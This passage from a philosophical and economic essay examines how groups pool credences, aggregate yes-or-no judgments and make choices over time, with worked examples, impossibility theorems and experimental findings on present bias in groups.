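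If the anvil factory had succeeded, the stockbroker would have offered a bet on balloons succeeding, at the same price and with the same result. Even if she had told the board her whole plan in advance, its rule would still have committed it to both purchases. But she could not have been sure of a profit from any single member, because a member of the balloon bloc would have refused the second bet after the anvil factory failed, and a member of the anvil bloc would have refused it after the factory succeeded.

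### Why the order matters

The table gives each bloc's credences in the four possible outcomes, and two ways of pooling them.

| Outcome | Anvil bloc | Balloon bloc | Linear pooling | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/4 |
| Only anvils succeed | 4/9 | 1/9 | 5/18 | 1/4 |
| Only balloons succeed | 1/9 | 4/9 | 5/18 | 1/4 |
| Both fail | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/4 |

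When anvils fail, only the last two rows remain. If the board averages first and then conditionalizes, its credence in balloons is 5/18 divided by (5/18 + 4/18), or 5/9. If the members conditionalize first and the board then averages, the blocs have credences of 1/3 and 2/3, and the average is 1/2. The board's rule is to average its members' current credences, so its credence is 1/2, but Conditionalization requires 5/9. With a credence of 5/9, it would have valued the second bet at about $16,440 and refused it.

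The two results differ because the failure of the anvil factory is also evidence about the blocs. The balloon bloc had given that failure a chance of 2/3, and the anvil bloc 1/3. Conditionalizing the average therefore gives the balloon bloc twice as much weight as the anvil bloc, and the result is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. Averaging again returns to equal weights and loses this information.

The board could therefore keep linear pooling if it adjusted the weights after each piece of news. In *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality*, Hedden credits a general result of this kind to Richard Pettigrew. But Acme's directors are supposed to have an equal say, and adjusting the weights would give one bloc twice the say of the other. It would also require the board to remember what everyone had forecast.

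### Geometric pooling

Geometric pooling replaces the ordinary average with a geometric one. For each complete outcome, you multiply the members' credences and take the nth root, where n is the number of members. You then scale the results to add up to 1. With Acme's two blocs, the figure for "only anvils succeed" is the square root of 4/9 × 1/9, which is 2/9. The other three outcomes also come to 2/9, so after scaling each outcome gets 1/4.

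The order of pooling and updating no longer matters, because learning that anvils failed removes two rows and scales up the rest, which gives the same result before or after multiplying. On this rule, Acme's credence that exactly one factory will succeed is 1/2. The first bet is then worth $18,500, so the board declines to pay $20,000 for it. The board would still buy the second bet, but that bet alone does not guarantee a loss.

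However, the rule overrides the directors' unanimous opinion. Every director gives the first bet a 5/9 chance of paying, but the board turns it down because its own credence is 1/2. The result also depends on how finely the board describes the possibilities. If the board had pooled only the credences in "exactly one factory succeeds" and "not exactly one", it would have reached 5/9.

Overriding the directors is less strange than it sounds, because they agree for opposite reasons. Most of the anvil bloc's 5/9 comes from the possibility that only anvils succeed, and the balloon bloc gives that possibility a 1/9 chance. Still, a shareholder might reasonably ask why the company refused a bet that every director wanted to take.

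### What no pooling rule can do

Russell and colleagues show that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. They ask for four things:

- Conditionalization: if all the members learn something, pooling their new credences gives the same result as conditionalizing the old group credences.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which credences.
- Neutrality: it makes no difference which possibility is which, only how the members' credences are spread over them.
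- Unanimity: if all the members have the same credence in a proposition, so does the group.

No rule satisfies all four. To see why, suppose two engineers know that exactly one of three pipes is leaking. The first has credences of 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7 in pipes 1, 2 and 3, and the second has 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. By Unanimity, the group's credence in pipe 3 must be 2/7. Pipes 1 and 2 must get equal credence, since swapping the engineers and also swapping pipes 1 and 2 leaves the credences unchanged, so each gets 5/14.

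A test then clears pipe 1. Conditionalizing the group's credences on this result gives 5/9 for pipe 2 and 4/9 for pipe 3. But the first engineer now has credence 2/3 in pipe 2 and 1/3 in pipe 3, and the second has the reverse. By symmetry, the group must give each of these pipes 1/2, which contradicts the 5/9.

The second impossibility result does not assume Neutrality, so it also covers rules that treat some possibilities differently from others. For a group of two, no rule satisfies Conditionalization, Anonymity and Unanimity. Together these conditions imply that if each member thinks pipe 2 is at least as likely as pipe 1, the group's ratio of pipe 2's probability to pipe 1's must be the average of the members' ratios. Suppose one engineer's credences for pipes 1, 2 and 3 are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, and the other's are 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. The first thinks pipe 2 is as likely as pipe 1, and the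 second thinks it is three times as likely, so the group must think it is twice as likely. By the same reasoning, the group must think pipe 3 is twice as likely as pipe 2, and therefore four times as likely as pipe 1. But both engineers think pipe 3 is three times as likely as pipe 1, so the group must too. The argument extends to any even number of members by dividing them into two blocs, but it is less clear whether the result holds for odd numbers.

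Another natural requirement is that the group's credence in a proposition depend only on its members' credences in that proposition. Earlier theorems show that any rule meeting both this requirement and Conditionalization must copy one member's credences.

Two kinds of rule remain, Fixed Prior rules and weighted geometric rules. Under a Fixed Prior rule, the group chooses prior credences in advance and conditionalizes them on what its members are certain of, ignoring the rest of their opinions. If a rule satisfies Conditionalization and Neutrality, and small changes in the members' credences never make the group's credences jump, it must be a weighted geometric rule. Such a rule raises each member's credence to the power of that member's weight, then multiplies the results.

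### Public and private information

Conditionalization, as Russell and colleagues define it for groups, applies only when all members learn the same thing. Dietrich, in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, argues that this is rare. He adds that a bookie can exploit a group that mishandles information learned by only one member, as long as the bookie learns it too. Groups also often receive information on which they have no credences. A flood committee may have a credence that the river will flood but none about what the radio will forecast, so it cannot conditionalize on the forecast in the ordinary way. It can still use Bayes' rule if it knows how much more likely the forecast would be before a flood than before a dry week.

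These distinctions produce six kinds of group Bayesianism. Dietrich works out which pooling rules each kind allows, assuming that the group has no opinion when none of its members does, that its credences do not jump, and that there is at least one possibility no member has ruled out.

| Who learns the information | The group has credences about it | The group has no credences about it |
|---|---|---|
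| All members | Weighted geometric, with at least one weight above zero | Weighted geometric, with weights that add up to 1 |
| One member only | Weighted geometric, with every weight above zero | Every weight equal to 1 |
| Any number of members | Weighted geometric, with every weight above zero | No rule |

The top left cell is essentially the result of Russell and colleagues, with corrections for cases such as every weight being zero, where the group would ignore its members. The exact weights hardly matter in the left-hand column, because a member who learns that something is false has zero credence in it, which makes the product zero.

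The right-hand column is harder to satisfy. Suppose the forecast is four times as likely before a flood as otherwise, and only one of the flood committee's three members hears it. Her odds of a flood go up by a factor of 4. The group's odds go up by 4 raised to the power of her weight, so her weight has to be 1 for the group's odds to rise as much as hers. The same applies to each member. But if all three hear the forecast, the group's odds go up by 4 raised to the sum of their weights, so the weights have to add up to 1. No set of weights meets both conditions. If each member has a weight of 1 and all three hear the forecast, the committee counts it three times and multiplies its odds by 64.

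Dietrich says one could conclude from this that groups cannot be fully Bayesian. But he also offers a milder reading, that the problem arises because the group has credences on too few questions. A committee could avoid the problem by asking its members what they have heard as well as what they think, so that it can count each forecast once.

Private information can also make a group look easier to exploit than it is. *A Dutch book for group decision-making?* (2009) describes three players who each receive a white or black hat at random in the dark. The chance that the hats are not all the same colour is 3/4, so a bookie can charge one of the players $3 for a ticket that pays $4 if they are not. When the light goes on, at least one player sees two matching hats and lowers her credence to 1/2. If she sells the bookie an identical ticket for $2, the bookie makes $1 whatever colours the hats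 are.

But a rational player would not offer to sell. Suppose the bookie chooses at random among those who offer. If all the hats match, all three players will offer, and each has only a 1/3 chance of being chosen. If they don't, only one will offer. So a player the bookie chooses should be 3/4 confident that the hats don't all match, and the ticket is worth $3. This reasoning doesn't help Acme's directors, because they already know everything the stockbroker knows and their rule determines the decision.

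### Yes-or-no judgments

Many committees vote on propositions without assigning probabilities to them. In *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2022) ask whether such a group can update consistently. One of their examples has three propositions: that atmospheric carbon dioxide is above a certain level (p), that if it is, the Arctic ice will melt by 2050 (p→q), and that the ice will melt by 2050 (q). The conditional is about what would happen if p were true, so a member can reject both p and p→q. A member's judgments are inconsistent only if they accept a proposition and its negation, or accept p and p→q while rejecting q.

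Three members vote, then learn that p is true and change their other judgments as little as possible. If changing q and changing p→q would be equally small changes, they change q.

| | p | p→q | q | p, after learning p | p→q, after learning p | q, after learning p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Member 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 3 | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
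| Majority | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the second member has to change anything besides p. She already accepted that high carbon dioxide would melt the ice, so she now accepts that the ice will melt, which creates a majority for q. If the group had instead revised its own earlier verdicts, it would have accepted p and changed nothing else, because its three "no" votes are consistent with p. So whether the group predicts that the ice will melt depends on whether the members or the group does the updating.

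Dietrich and List prove that changing the voting threshold does not help, unless the group requires unanimity. Their more general main theorem applies whenever the agenda includes at least three propositions that cannot all be true together, but could be if any one were removed. Almost every agenda with logically connected propositions meets this condition. They also assume a reasonable way of revising judgments, which means accepting what you learn, changing nothing if you already accepted it, and never going from complete and consistent judgments to incomplete or inconsistent ones. Under these assumptions, no voting rule that meets the five conditions below gives the same result in both orders.

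| Condition on the voting rule | What a group loses by dropping it |
|---|---|
| It works for any mix of complete and consistent individual judgments | Some disagreements leave the group without a result |
| The result is not the same whatever the members think | The members have no influence |
| Extra support for an accepted proposition never overturns it | Winning a vote could make a proposition lose |
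| There is no fixed set of members such that the group accepts exactly what they all accept | Outsiders have no say, or the group is undecided whenever insiders disagree |
| The votes on each proposition alone settle it, in the same way for every proposition | The group treats some propositions as more basic than others |

The theorem does not assume that the group's own judgments are consistent, so tolerating some contradictions does not let a group avoid its result. A group can avoid it if its members' opinions happen to be suitably similar, for example if more than half of them hold exactly the same judgments on everything.

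Dietrich and List think the last condition is the most doubtful. Without it, the group can vote on just the premises, p and p→q, and derive its view on q from the results. It must also revise in the same way, updating its verdicts on the premises first and then deriving the rest. The order no longer matters. In the example, the group accepts p and rejects p→q in either order, but these verdicts don't settle q, so it has no view on whether the ice will melt.

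Even when the premises settle the conclusion, the group may reach one that most members do not accept. Suppose that one member accepts p, p→q and q, another accepts only p, and a third accepts only p→q. The group then accepts both premises and concludes q, though two of the three members do not accept q. Because the group derives all its conclusions from premises, it may also fail to accept a conclusion that it learns directly. For example, the group might keep predicting that the ice will melt even after a reliable source says it will not.

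### What the group's evidence supports

All these theorems assume that what a group ought to believe depends on what its members believe. Hedden rejects this assumption. He thinks a group, like a person, ought to have the attitudes its own evidence supports. His rule for individuals therefore also applies to groups, with the group's total evidence in place of the person's. A group that follows this rule satisfies Conditionalization unless it loses evidence.

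We can't use this theory to judge Acme until we know what evidence the board has. We can't tell from the directors' credences alone whether the anvil bloc had read a market survey or was just optimistic. If both blocs had the same evidence, Uniqueness implies that at least one of them misjudged it, and we have no reason to expect the average of their credences to be right.

We also need to know what counts as a group's evidence. Hedden suggests three ways to define it from the members' evidence. Pooled evidence includes everything that at least one member has as evidence, majority evidence includes what more than half of them have, and common-ground evidence includes only what they all have. He prefers a fourth option, on which the group's evidence also depends on how the group is organised, for example on whether a report reaches the people who make decisions.

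An example of his, slightly extended, shows how much the definition of group evidence matters. Someone draws an object from an urn that holds equal numbers of black cubes, white cubes, black balls and white balls. Two members of a group learn that the object is black, and the third learns that it is a cube. Each of them is 1/2 confident that it is a black cube. On pooled evidence, the group has learned both facts, so it should be certain that the object is a black cube. On majority evidence, it has learned only that the object is black, so its credence should be 1/2. On common-ground evidence, it has learned only that the object is black or a cube, which leaves three equally likely kinds of object, so its credence should be 1/3.

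The example also shows why Hedden is willing to give up Unanimity. All three members have the same credence, but for different reasons, and together those reasons can support a different credence.

His theory depends on Uniqueness and on the assumption that evidence must be true. Without Uniqueness, a group could believe both a claim and its opposite while each belief fitted its evidence. If evidence could be false, a group's evidence, like the birdwatcher's, might include both a claim and its denial.

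Buchak and Pettit argue in *Reasons and Rationality* that a group can follow its evidence and still be incoherent. They think a group has contact with the world through its members' beliefs, so those beliefs are its evidence. Suppose a drainage committee has three members. The first believes that the culvert is blocked but no heavy rain is coming, the second that heavy rain is coming but the culvert is clear, and the third that the culvert is blocked and heavy rain is coming. Most members then believe that the culvert is blocked, most believe that heavy rain is coming, and most believe that these are not both true. If the committee believes whatever most of its members believe, it contradicts itself, even though it is following its evidence in Buchak and Pettit's sense.

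Hedden replies that a majority can believe something false, so its beliefs are not automatically evidence. At most two of the three majority opinions about the culvert can be true, so the committee's evidence cannot include all three.

This is correct if evidence must be true, but the committee can't tell which of the three opinions is false. It would do better to treat the votes themselves as evidence. Two members think the culvert is blocked, two think rain is coming, and two think these are not both true. These facts about the votes do not contradict one another, and the committee can ask what they support together, as the planning office did with its two surveyors. This avoids the contradiction while keeping the plausible part of Buchak and Pettit's view, that members' opinions are a group's main source of information.

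Buchak and Pettit also object that a group could not use a theory like Hedden's to correct itself. If you notice that your beliefs conflict, you can infer that at least one of them goes beyond your evidence. A committee can't infer this when its majority views conflict, because its members may have different evidence and each may have judged it well. Hedden answers that we should separate what a group ought to believe from the procedure it should use to reach those beliefs. A person can't always tell what her evidence supports either, but it doesn't follow that she ought to believe something other than what it supports. Whether a committee should vote, average or appoint an expert is a practical question about how well each method works.

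### When a member leaves

The theorems about pooling and voting all concern groups whose members stay the same. Suppose the three members of a committee have credences of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2 that a dam is unsafe. Without anyone learning anything new about the dam, one of the members at 0.8 retires and is replaced by someone who has read the same file but has a credence of 0.2.

| Pooling rule | Before (0.8, 0.8, 0.2) | After (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) |
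|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Geometric | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Every weight equal to 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Fixed Prior | No change | No change |

Geometric pooling protected Acme, but it does slightly worse than linear pooling here. Under linear pooling, a trader who knows about the retirement can sell the committee a $100 ticket on the dam's being unsafe for $60 and buy it back for $40 after the new member arrives. Under geometric pooling, the prices are about $61.35 and $38.65. This does not contradict the theorems, which cover only cases where the group's members learn something. Hedden notes in passing that geometric pooling offers no guarantee once the membership changes.

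The new committee has violated Conditionalization if it is the same agent as the old one, but not otherwise. On Hedden's theory, the committee was wrong at least once whether or not it is the same agent, because its evidence didn't change and the same evidence supports the same credence. If the retiring member took evidence with her, as the bridge inspector did, the committee may be right to change its credence, depending on what counts as a group's evidence. A time-slice theorist who rejects Uniqueness may find nothing wrong with either credence or with the change.

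If a pooling rule guarantees that replacing a member with someone who has the same evidence never changes the group's credence, the rule must ignore the members' opinions and use only their evidence, as the Fixed Prior rule does. Under such a rule, we could replace all the committee's members, one at a time, with people who have the same evidence but any opinions we liked about the dam, and the committee's credence would stay the same.

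The committee could instead record its figure of 0.6 and change it only when new evidence arrived. Its credence would then depend on its history as well as its present members. This satisfies Conditionalization and doesn't require Uniqueness. But if the other two members were also replaced by people at 0.2, the committee would still officially be 0.6 confident that the dam was unsafe, although none of its members would be.

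The same arithmetic applies to a firm that averages forecasts from three AI models. If it replaces one that says 0.8 with a successor that says 0.2, its forecast drops from 0.6 to 0.4, even if the successor has the same documents. A firm that uses only one model faces a similar choice when it replaces that model. It can adopt the new model's forecasts, or keep the old ones until there is new evidence.

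### Are these groups irrational?

The impossibility theorems show that a group can't satisfy every condition on a certain list. They don't show which condition it should give up, or that any particular group is irrational. Russell and colleagues keep Conditionalization because a group that violates it is open to a diachronic Dutch book. Dietrich calls linear pooling's failure to satisfy Conditionalization a "death penalty" for that method. Hedden thinks the fact that a procedure can produce incoherent results is not a decisive objection to it, because a slightly inconsistent set of sensible beliefs can be closer to what the evidence supports than a conspiracy theorist's perfectly coherent beliefs.

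The Dutch book argument is more convincing against Acme than against the bridge engineer. On Friday, the engineer could say that Monday's credences were no longer hers. Acme's board has a standing rule, and on the day it buys the first bet it can already work out that the rule will make it buy the second. A time-slice theorist can therefore criticise the board for buying the first bet that day while keeping the rule, without appealing to a diachronic norm.

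That criticism requires a stockbroker who offers the right bets, and the sum at stake is modest, $1,000 on an outlay of $38,000. For a committee that publishes an annual risk estimate and never bets on it, the convenience of averaging may well be worth an occasional inconsistency. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) accordingly judge pooling rules by the practical and epistemic goals they serve as well as by formal conditions. How often averaging makes real groups seriously inconsistent is an empirical question, and Hedden points out that researchers have studied it much less than the corresponding problems with voting on preferences.

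Strict consistency requires a group to give up more when its membership changes. Acme can achieve it by switching to geometric pooling and occasionally overruling its directors, but the dam committee can achieve it only by making its credence independent of what its present members think of the evidence, which makes it matter much less who sits on the committee.

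## Group preferences over time: theorems and laboratory experiments

Acme's directors disagreed about facts, which further evidence could have settled. Groups also disagree about how long to wait for a benefit, and evidence may not favour either side. For example, some members of a pension board may want higher payments now, while others would rather let the fund grow. Such a board can abandon its own plans even if its membership stays the same and no member changes their mind.

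### Ten now or thirteen later

Economists describe patience with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a person multiplies the value of a benefit for each period she must wait. Suppose a group has two members, Ivan, with a discount factor of 0.5, and Petra, with a discount factor of 0.9. They share whatever the group receives and get the same value from each unit of it. The group ranks options by the average of their valuations.

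| Option, valued from today | Ivan | Petra | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 13 one period later | 6.5 | 11.7 | 9.1 |
| 10 in period 5 | 0.31 | 5.90 | 3.11 |
| 13 in period 6 | 0.20 | 6.91 | 3.56 |

The group prefers 10 now to 13 a period later. But if both options are five periods further off, it prefers the 13, so today it plans to wait for period 6. When period 5 arrives, the choice is between 10 now and 13 a period later, and the group takes the 10. (In fact it changes its mind in period 4, when it values the 10 at 7 and the 13 at 6.89.)

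Ivan would always take the 10 and Petra would always wait, but the group's choice changes because Ivan hardly cares which option it picks when both are far off. Seen from today, waiting for period 6 makes him worse off by 0.11 and Petra better off by 1.00, so the group follows her preference. In period 5, waiting makes him worse off by 3.5 and her better off by 1.7, so the group follows his. The group is more impatient about near choices than distant ones, a pattern economists call present bias.

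It also leaves the group open to something like a money pump. Today the group would give up about 0.4 units to lock in the later option, and in period 5 it would give up almost 0.9 units to undo the lock.

### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

The problem extends beyond this example. In *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011), the economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv prove that a group is always present-biased if it ranks options by a weighted average of its members' valuations, gives weight to at least two members with different discount factors, and all its members value each period's benefits in the same way.

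Their main theorem covers other ways of combining preferences as well. It concerns groups that rank streams of benefits by a single score, and it asks for three things:

- Efficiency: if every member prefers one stream to another, so does the group.
- No dictator: the group's ranking does not simply copy one member's.
- Time consistency: the group's ranking of two streams stays the same if both are moved later, and does not depend on periods in which the two streams are identical.

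If the members have different discount factors, no smooth scoring rule satisfies all three. The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), states the same conclusion.

An older result by Tjalling Koopmans implies that a group whose ranking is time-consistent in this sense must use one constant discount factor. Suppose Ivan and Petra's group compromises on 0.7. Someone offers them 4.7 extra units now and 10 in two periods, in return for 14 units next period.

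| Who evaluates the offer | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ivan (0.5) | 4.7 − 0.5 × 14 + 0.25 × 10 | +0.2 |
| Petra (0.9) | 4.7 − 0.9 × 14 + 0.81 × 10 | +0.2 |
| The group (0.7) | 4.7 − 0.7 × 14 + 0.49 × 10 | −0.2 |

Both members want the deal, Ivan mostly for the early gain and Petra for the late one, but the group turns it down. Jackson and Yariv show that an offer of this kind exists whenever the group's discount factor differs from every member's. An efficient group must therefore adopt one member's discount factor. If no two members have the same discount factor, the group must also value each period's benefits as the member whose factor it adopts does.

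The theorem requires at least three periods, because with only two a group can average its members' discount factors without overruling a unanimous preference. It also doesn't apply if the members are equally patient, however much they differ over what the money is for. For any given set of members, one of them gets their way, but this dictator need not be the same person in every group.

Majority voting does not solve the problem, because it does not produce a stable ranking. Suppose the group's three members have discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1, and vote on three streams.

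| Stream | Benefits in periods 1, 2 and 3 | Member with factor 0 | Member with factor 0.5 | Member with factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Two members prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C. The group's preferences therefore form a cycle, though each member's ranking is transitive.

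### Judging from the founding date

Antony Millner and Geoffrey Heal think the theorem has a narrower meaning than its title suggests. In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (2018), they argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines two separate properties, stationarity and time invariance. Stationarity concerns rankings made on a single date. If you prefer one option to another today, you still prefer it today when both are delayed by the same amount of time. Time invariance concerns rankings made on different dates, and requires you to rank options the same way on every date. Options are described by how far ahead they are, so a time-invariant group that prefers 10 now to 13 next period will, when choosing next year, still prefer 10 immediately to 13 a period later.

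Millner and Heal use the term time consistency only for a third property, that a plan judged best at one date is still judged best at later dates. Any two of the three properties imply the third. Ivan and Petra each have all three. Their group lacks stationarity, as the first table shows, so it can have at most one of the other two, but it can choose which.

To stay consistent, the group must let its members' weights change. The group multiplies each member's original weight by their discount factor once for every period since the founding, then scales the weights to add up to 1. If the weights start out equal, by period 5 Ivan's is 0.5⁵ and Petra's is 0.9⁵ before scaling, and about 5% and 95% after. The group now values 13 a period later at 13 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.9), or about 11.4, so it waits as planned. By period 10, Ivan's weight is about 0.3%.

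Millner and Heal point out that the same choices, which look unfair to Ivan, can be described another way. We can keep the weights equal and measure how well each member's life has gone since the founding, discounting from that date. On this description Ivan still has his vote, but he cares mostly about the early periods, and the group already took account of that when it chose what to do in those periods. We can't tell from his own choices which description is right, because both imply the same preferences about the future.

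The drawback of consistency is that it gives the founding date a special status. If the group had started counting two periods later, it would have given Ivan more weight in period 5. It would still have chosen to wait, but in closer cases its decision would depend on the starting date.

### Twins, oil and new members

*Collective Intertemporal Choice* (Millner and Heal 2016), an earlier version of the paper, uses two stories to ask when a group should care about its starting date. In the first, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune on their sixtieth birthday, and a planner gives them equal shares. Ada is impatient and spends most of hers within ten years, while Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner who returns after ten years would treat the sisters as having an equal claim to whatever is left, and would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would find that outrageous because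 they think the past ten years matter, and the date of the bequest is a natural place to start counting.

In the second story, a country discovers an oil deposit that will last for generations. Its citizens differ in how much they care about future generations, and in each period the people then alive decide how much to extract by balancing their own views. Millner and Heal think time invariance describes this case better, because past and future citizens have no voice in the decision. They stress that this is a claim about how such decisions will probably be made, not how they should be. A planner who wanted to be fair to all generations could add up the lifetime welfare of everyone, including the unborn, and her plan would be time-consistent. But living citizens would then have to set aside their own views on how much future people matter.

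A committee with changing members is somewhere between the two stories. Suppose Ivan and Petra both retire in period 5, and their successors have the same discount factors. If the successors make a new judgment and give each other equal weight, they take the 10. This resembles the time-slice view, since they act on their present preferences and give the founders' ranking no authority of its own. If they keep the weights that run from the founding date, they wait for the 13, which resembles following a diachronic norm.

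The twins story gives the new cohort little reason for that loyalty. Ada has already enjoyed her money, so her share should not be increased, but Ivan's successor has enjoyed nothing. If the group gives her 5% of the say because Ivan had his turn, it penalizes her for benefits that he received. So the fairness argument for a founding date is strongest when the membership stays the same and weakens as members are replaced.

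Even for a fixed group, the argument may not need a diachronic norm. If the planner now cares about how well the twins' whole lives go, her present values are enough to explain why she leaves Bertha's savings alone. Caring about the past is compatible with Hedden's Synchronicity, which implies only that the planner has no basic duty to keep caring about it because she once did. If she comes to think that only the future matters, a time-slice theorist can say her new values are bad, but not that she is irrational for having changed them.

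The time-slice view does not require time invariance either. A group whose weights change with the date has a coherent ranking at each moment, and so does a group that always judges afresh. Time-slice theorists therefore object to neither, whereas a defender of diachronic norms will object to the group that judges afresh when it drops its plan.

### Planners in a laboratory

Jackson and Yariv also tested how people choose on behalf of others. They recruited 60 subjects at the University of California, Los Angeles, and gave each 38 choices between two sets of payoffs for a group of three. After each round, the computer paired the subjects at random and paid each one the amount their partner's choice gave to a randomly assigned group member. Subjects earned $39 on average, plus a $5 fee for turning up.

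Students' real patience is hard to measure, so the experimenters assigned them artificial discount factors. Tokens of three colours stood for three periods, and a member with a discount factor of 0.9 got 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 cents for a red one and 0.81 cents for a grey one. In the main sessions the subjects saw only the resulting payoffs. In one pair of choices, the first two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third got 80 whatever happened.

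| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 tokens in the first period | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 tokens in the second period | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 tokens in the second period | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 tokens in the third period | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

More than a third of the subjects took the 105 tokens in the first choice and the 160 tokens in the second, as a planner who simply adds up payoffs would. Subjects faced two more pairs of this kind. Overall, 75% of the subjects were present-biased and only one of the 60 was time-consistent in Jackson and Yariv's sense. The others were biased towards the future or inconsistent in mixed ways. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would match on all three pairs one time in eight, so carelessness alone does not explain the shortage of consistent planners. The published report, *Present Bias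 and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv 2014), gives the same proportions. Roughly a third of the subjects behaved as if they cared only about the total, and the rest also cared about inequality.

Millner and Heal object that the study did not test time consistency. To test it, an experimenter would have to let a subject choose a plan, give the group its first-period payoff, and then ask the subject whether to continue. The subjects in Los Angeles made each choice once, and no time passed between the original and the delayed version. They violated stationarity, as anyone would who takes account of members with different discount factors. This objection seems right. The study is good evidence that people combine others' preferences in a way that would lead to reversals if they always judged afresh, but nobody in it went back on a plan.

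Millner and Heal find some support for their view in a 2014 study of household spending. In that study, Adams and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that households discount the future at one constant rate, but found that many households behaved as if they were following a consistent plan in which the partners' weights shifted over time.

### Groups that come back a month later

*Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions* (Denant-Boèmont, Diecidue and L'Haridon, 2013) reports an experiment in Rennes, France, in which 12 groups of five people met three times, four weeks apart. Subjects said what sum at an earlier date they valued as much as €100 at a later one. Groups answered the same questions about €500, which the members would share equally. Before each group decision, the members took four anonymous straw polls and saw one another's answers. They then voted, and the group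 adopted the median answer.

The experimenters tested consistency by asking about the same pair of dates in two sessions. In the first session, for instance, a subject compared money in four weeks with money in eight weeks. In the second, four weeks later, she compared money that day with money in four weeks. If she gave the same sum both times, the ratio of her answers was 1.

| | First comparison | Second comparison |
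|---|---|---|
| Individuals, average ratio | 1.020 | 0.967 |
| Groups, average ratio | 0.993 | 0.991 |

Only the 0.967 differed from 1 by more than chance would explain. The individuals' departures were small on average, and the 0.967 reflected people being more patient than they had planned, the opposite of giving in to temptation. The groups were more patient and more consistent than the individuals. In about 81% of group decisions, they would not accept any less money to get it sooner, compared with 42% of individual decisions.

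A group that always insists on the full €500 is automatically consistent, and ten of the twelve groups were classed as patient. With so few groups, the test could also have missed moderate reversals. For the nine groups with complete data, Denant-Boèmont and colleagues then combined the members' individual answers to calculate what a planner would have chosen. The planner's choices were inconsistent in one of the two comparisons, although the same people had been consistent when they talked and voted.

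This does not refute Jackson and Yariv's theorem, because the groups did not treat their members' preferences evenly. Of the subjects who were patient on their own, 78% saw their group choose as they would have in more than four of its six decisions, while none of the impatient subjects did. The straw polls seem to have pulled the groups towards the patient answer, which was also an obvious one for everybody to agree on. The published article, *Patience and time consistency in collective decisions* (Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon, 2016), adds checks suggesting that neither repeating the choices nor deciding for other people explains the result.

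By contrast, a later field experiment suggests that pairs can be more present-biased than individuals. In *Fickle groups*, Chaudhry and Hussain (2024) asked 425 female community health workers in Pakistan to divide household visits, a normal part of their job, between two days a week apart. The workers chose a week before the first day and again on the day itself, both alone and in randomly formed pairs. When choosing on the day, individuals assigned about 9% fewer visits to that day than they had a week earlier, and pairs assigned 13% fewer. The more present-biased member had more influence on the pair's bias.

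Chaudhry and Hussain suggest that earlier studies reached different results because they used money, which people can borrow or save outside the experiment, and because they studied groups that had formed themselves, such as couples. The second explanation does not cover the Rennes groups, which the experimenters formed at random. The task may explain the difference, since it is easier to be patient about €500 in a bank transfer than about walking round a village today. The procedure may also explain it. Five people who vote have a median member, and in Rennes the polls let everyone see that most of the others were patient. A pair has to bargain, and the member who can't face the work may hold out. The four-point gap is modest, and the brief gives no margin of error for it.

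Nobody knows yet which of these differences matters. But even an experiment that settled this could not show whether rationality requires groups to be consistent. A norm can be correct even if most people break it, as with many rules of probability. Groups can also be consistent when no norm requires it. The Rennes groups might have kept to their answers because they felt bound by them, or because they wanted the same thing every time they met, and a time-slice theorist can accept the second explanation. Reversals are just as ambiguous. A health worker who cuts her visits on the day may have given in to temptation or learned that her child is ill.

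Experiments can still show how much a norm of consistency would burden a group's members. The burden is small if ordinary discussion already keeps the group consistent. But if consistency requires the group to overrule its impatient members, as it did in Rennes, those members are entitled to ask for a reason.

### Giving weight to past values

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes a position for individuals between the extremes of loyalty to the founding date and judging afresh. The book is about people whose values change over their lives, such as someone choosing a career that she will see differently in twenty years. Pettigrew treats her decision like that of a group whose members disagree. Her past, present and future selves each have their own values, and he argues that she should choose by a weighted average of them.

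Future selves should clearly count, since they will live with the results. The case for past selves is harder to make, because they are gone and nothing can now please them. Pettigrew includes them because they made sacrifices from which you benefit. Your younger self may have studied when she wanted to go out, or saved money that you are about to spend. If another person had done this for you, you would owe her wishes some consideration, and he thinks that your past selves have a similar claim, though it does not let them veto your choices.

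Suppose a charitable foundation has replaced its entire board since it began. The founding members worked unpaid for years to raise the endowment and cared most about rural clinics. The present members prefer scholarships. Suppose also that we can score each use of the money out of 10.

| Weight on the founders' values | Scholarships (founders 2, present board 8) | Clinics (founders 9, present board 6) |
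|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| 0.25 | 6.5 | 6.75 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 9.0 |

With a weight of 0.2, the board still funds scholarships by a small margin, but with 0.25 it funds clinics. A board that adopted Pettigrew's proposal would therefore often do what it wanted, but not when its own preference was weak and the founders' was strong. This calculation works only if 8 points mean the same to both boards, which is hard to establish even for one person at two different times.

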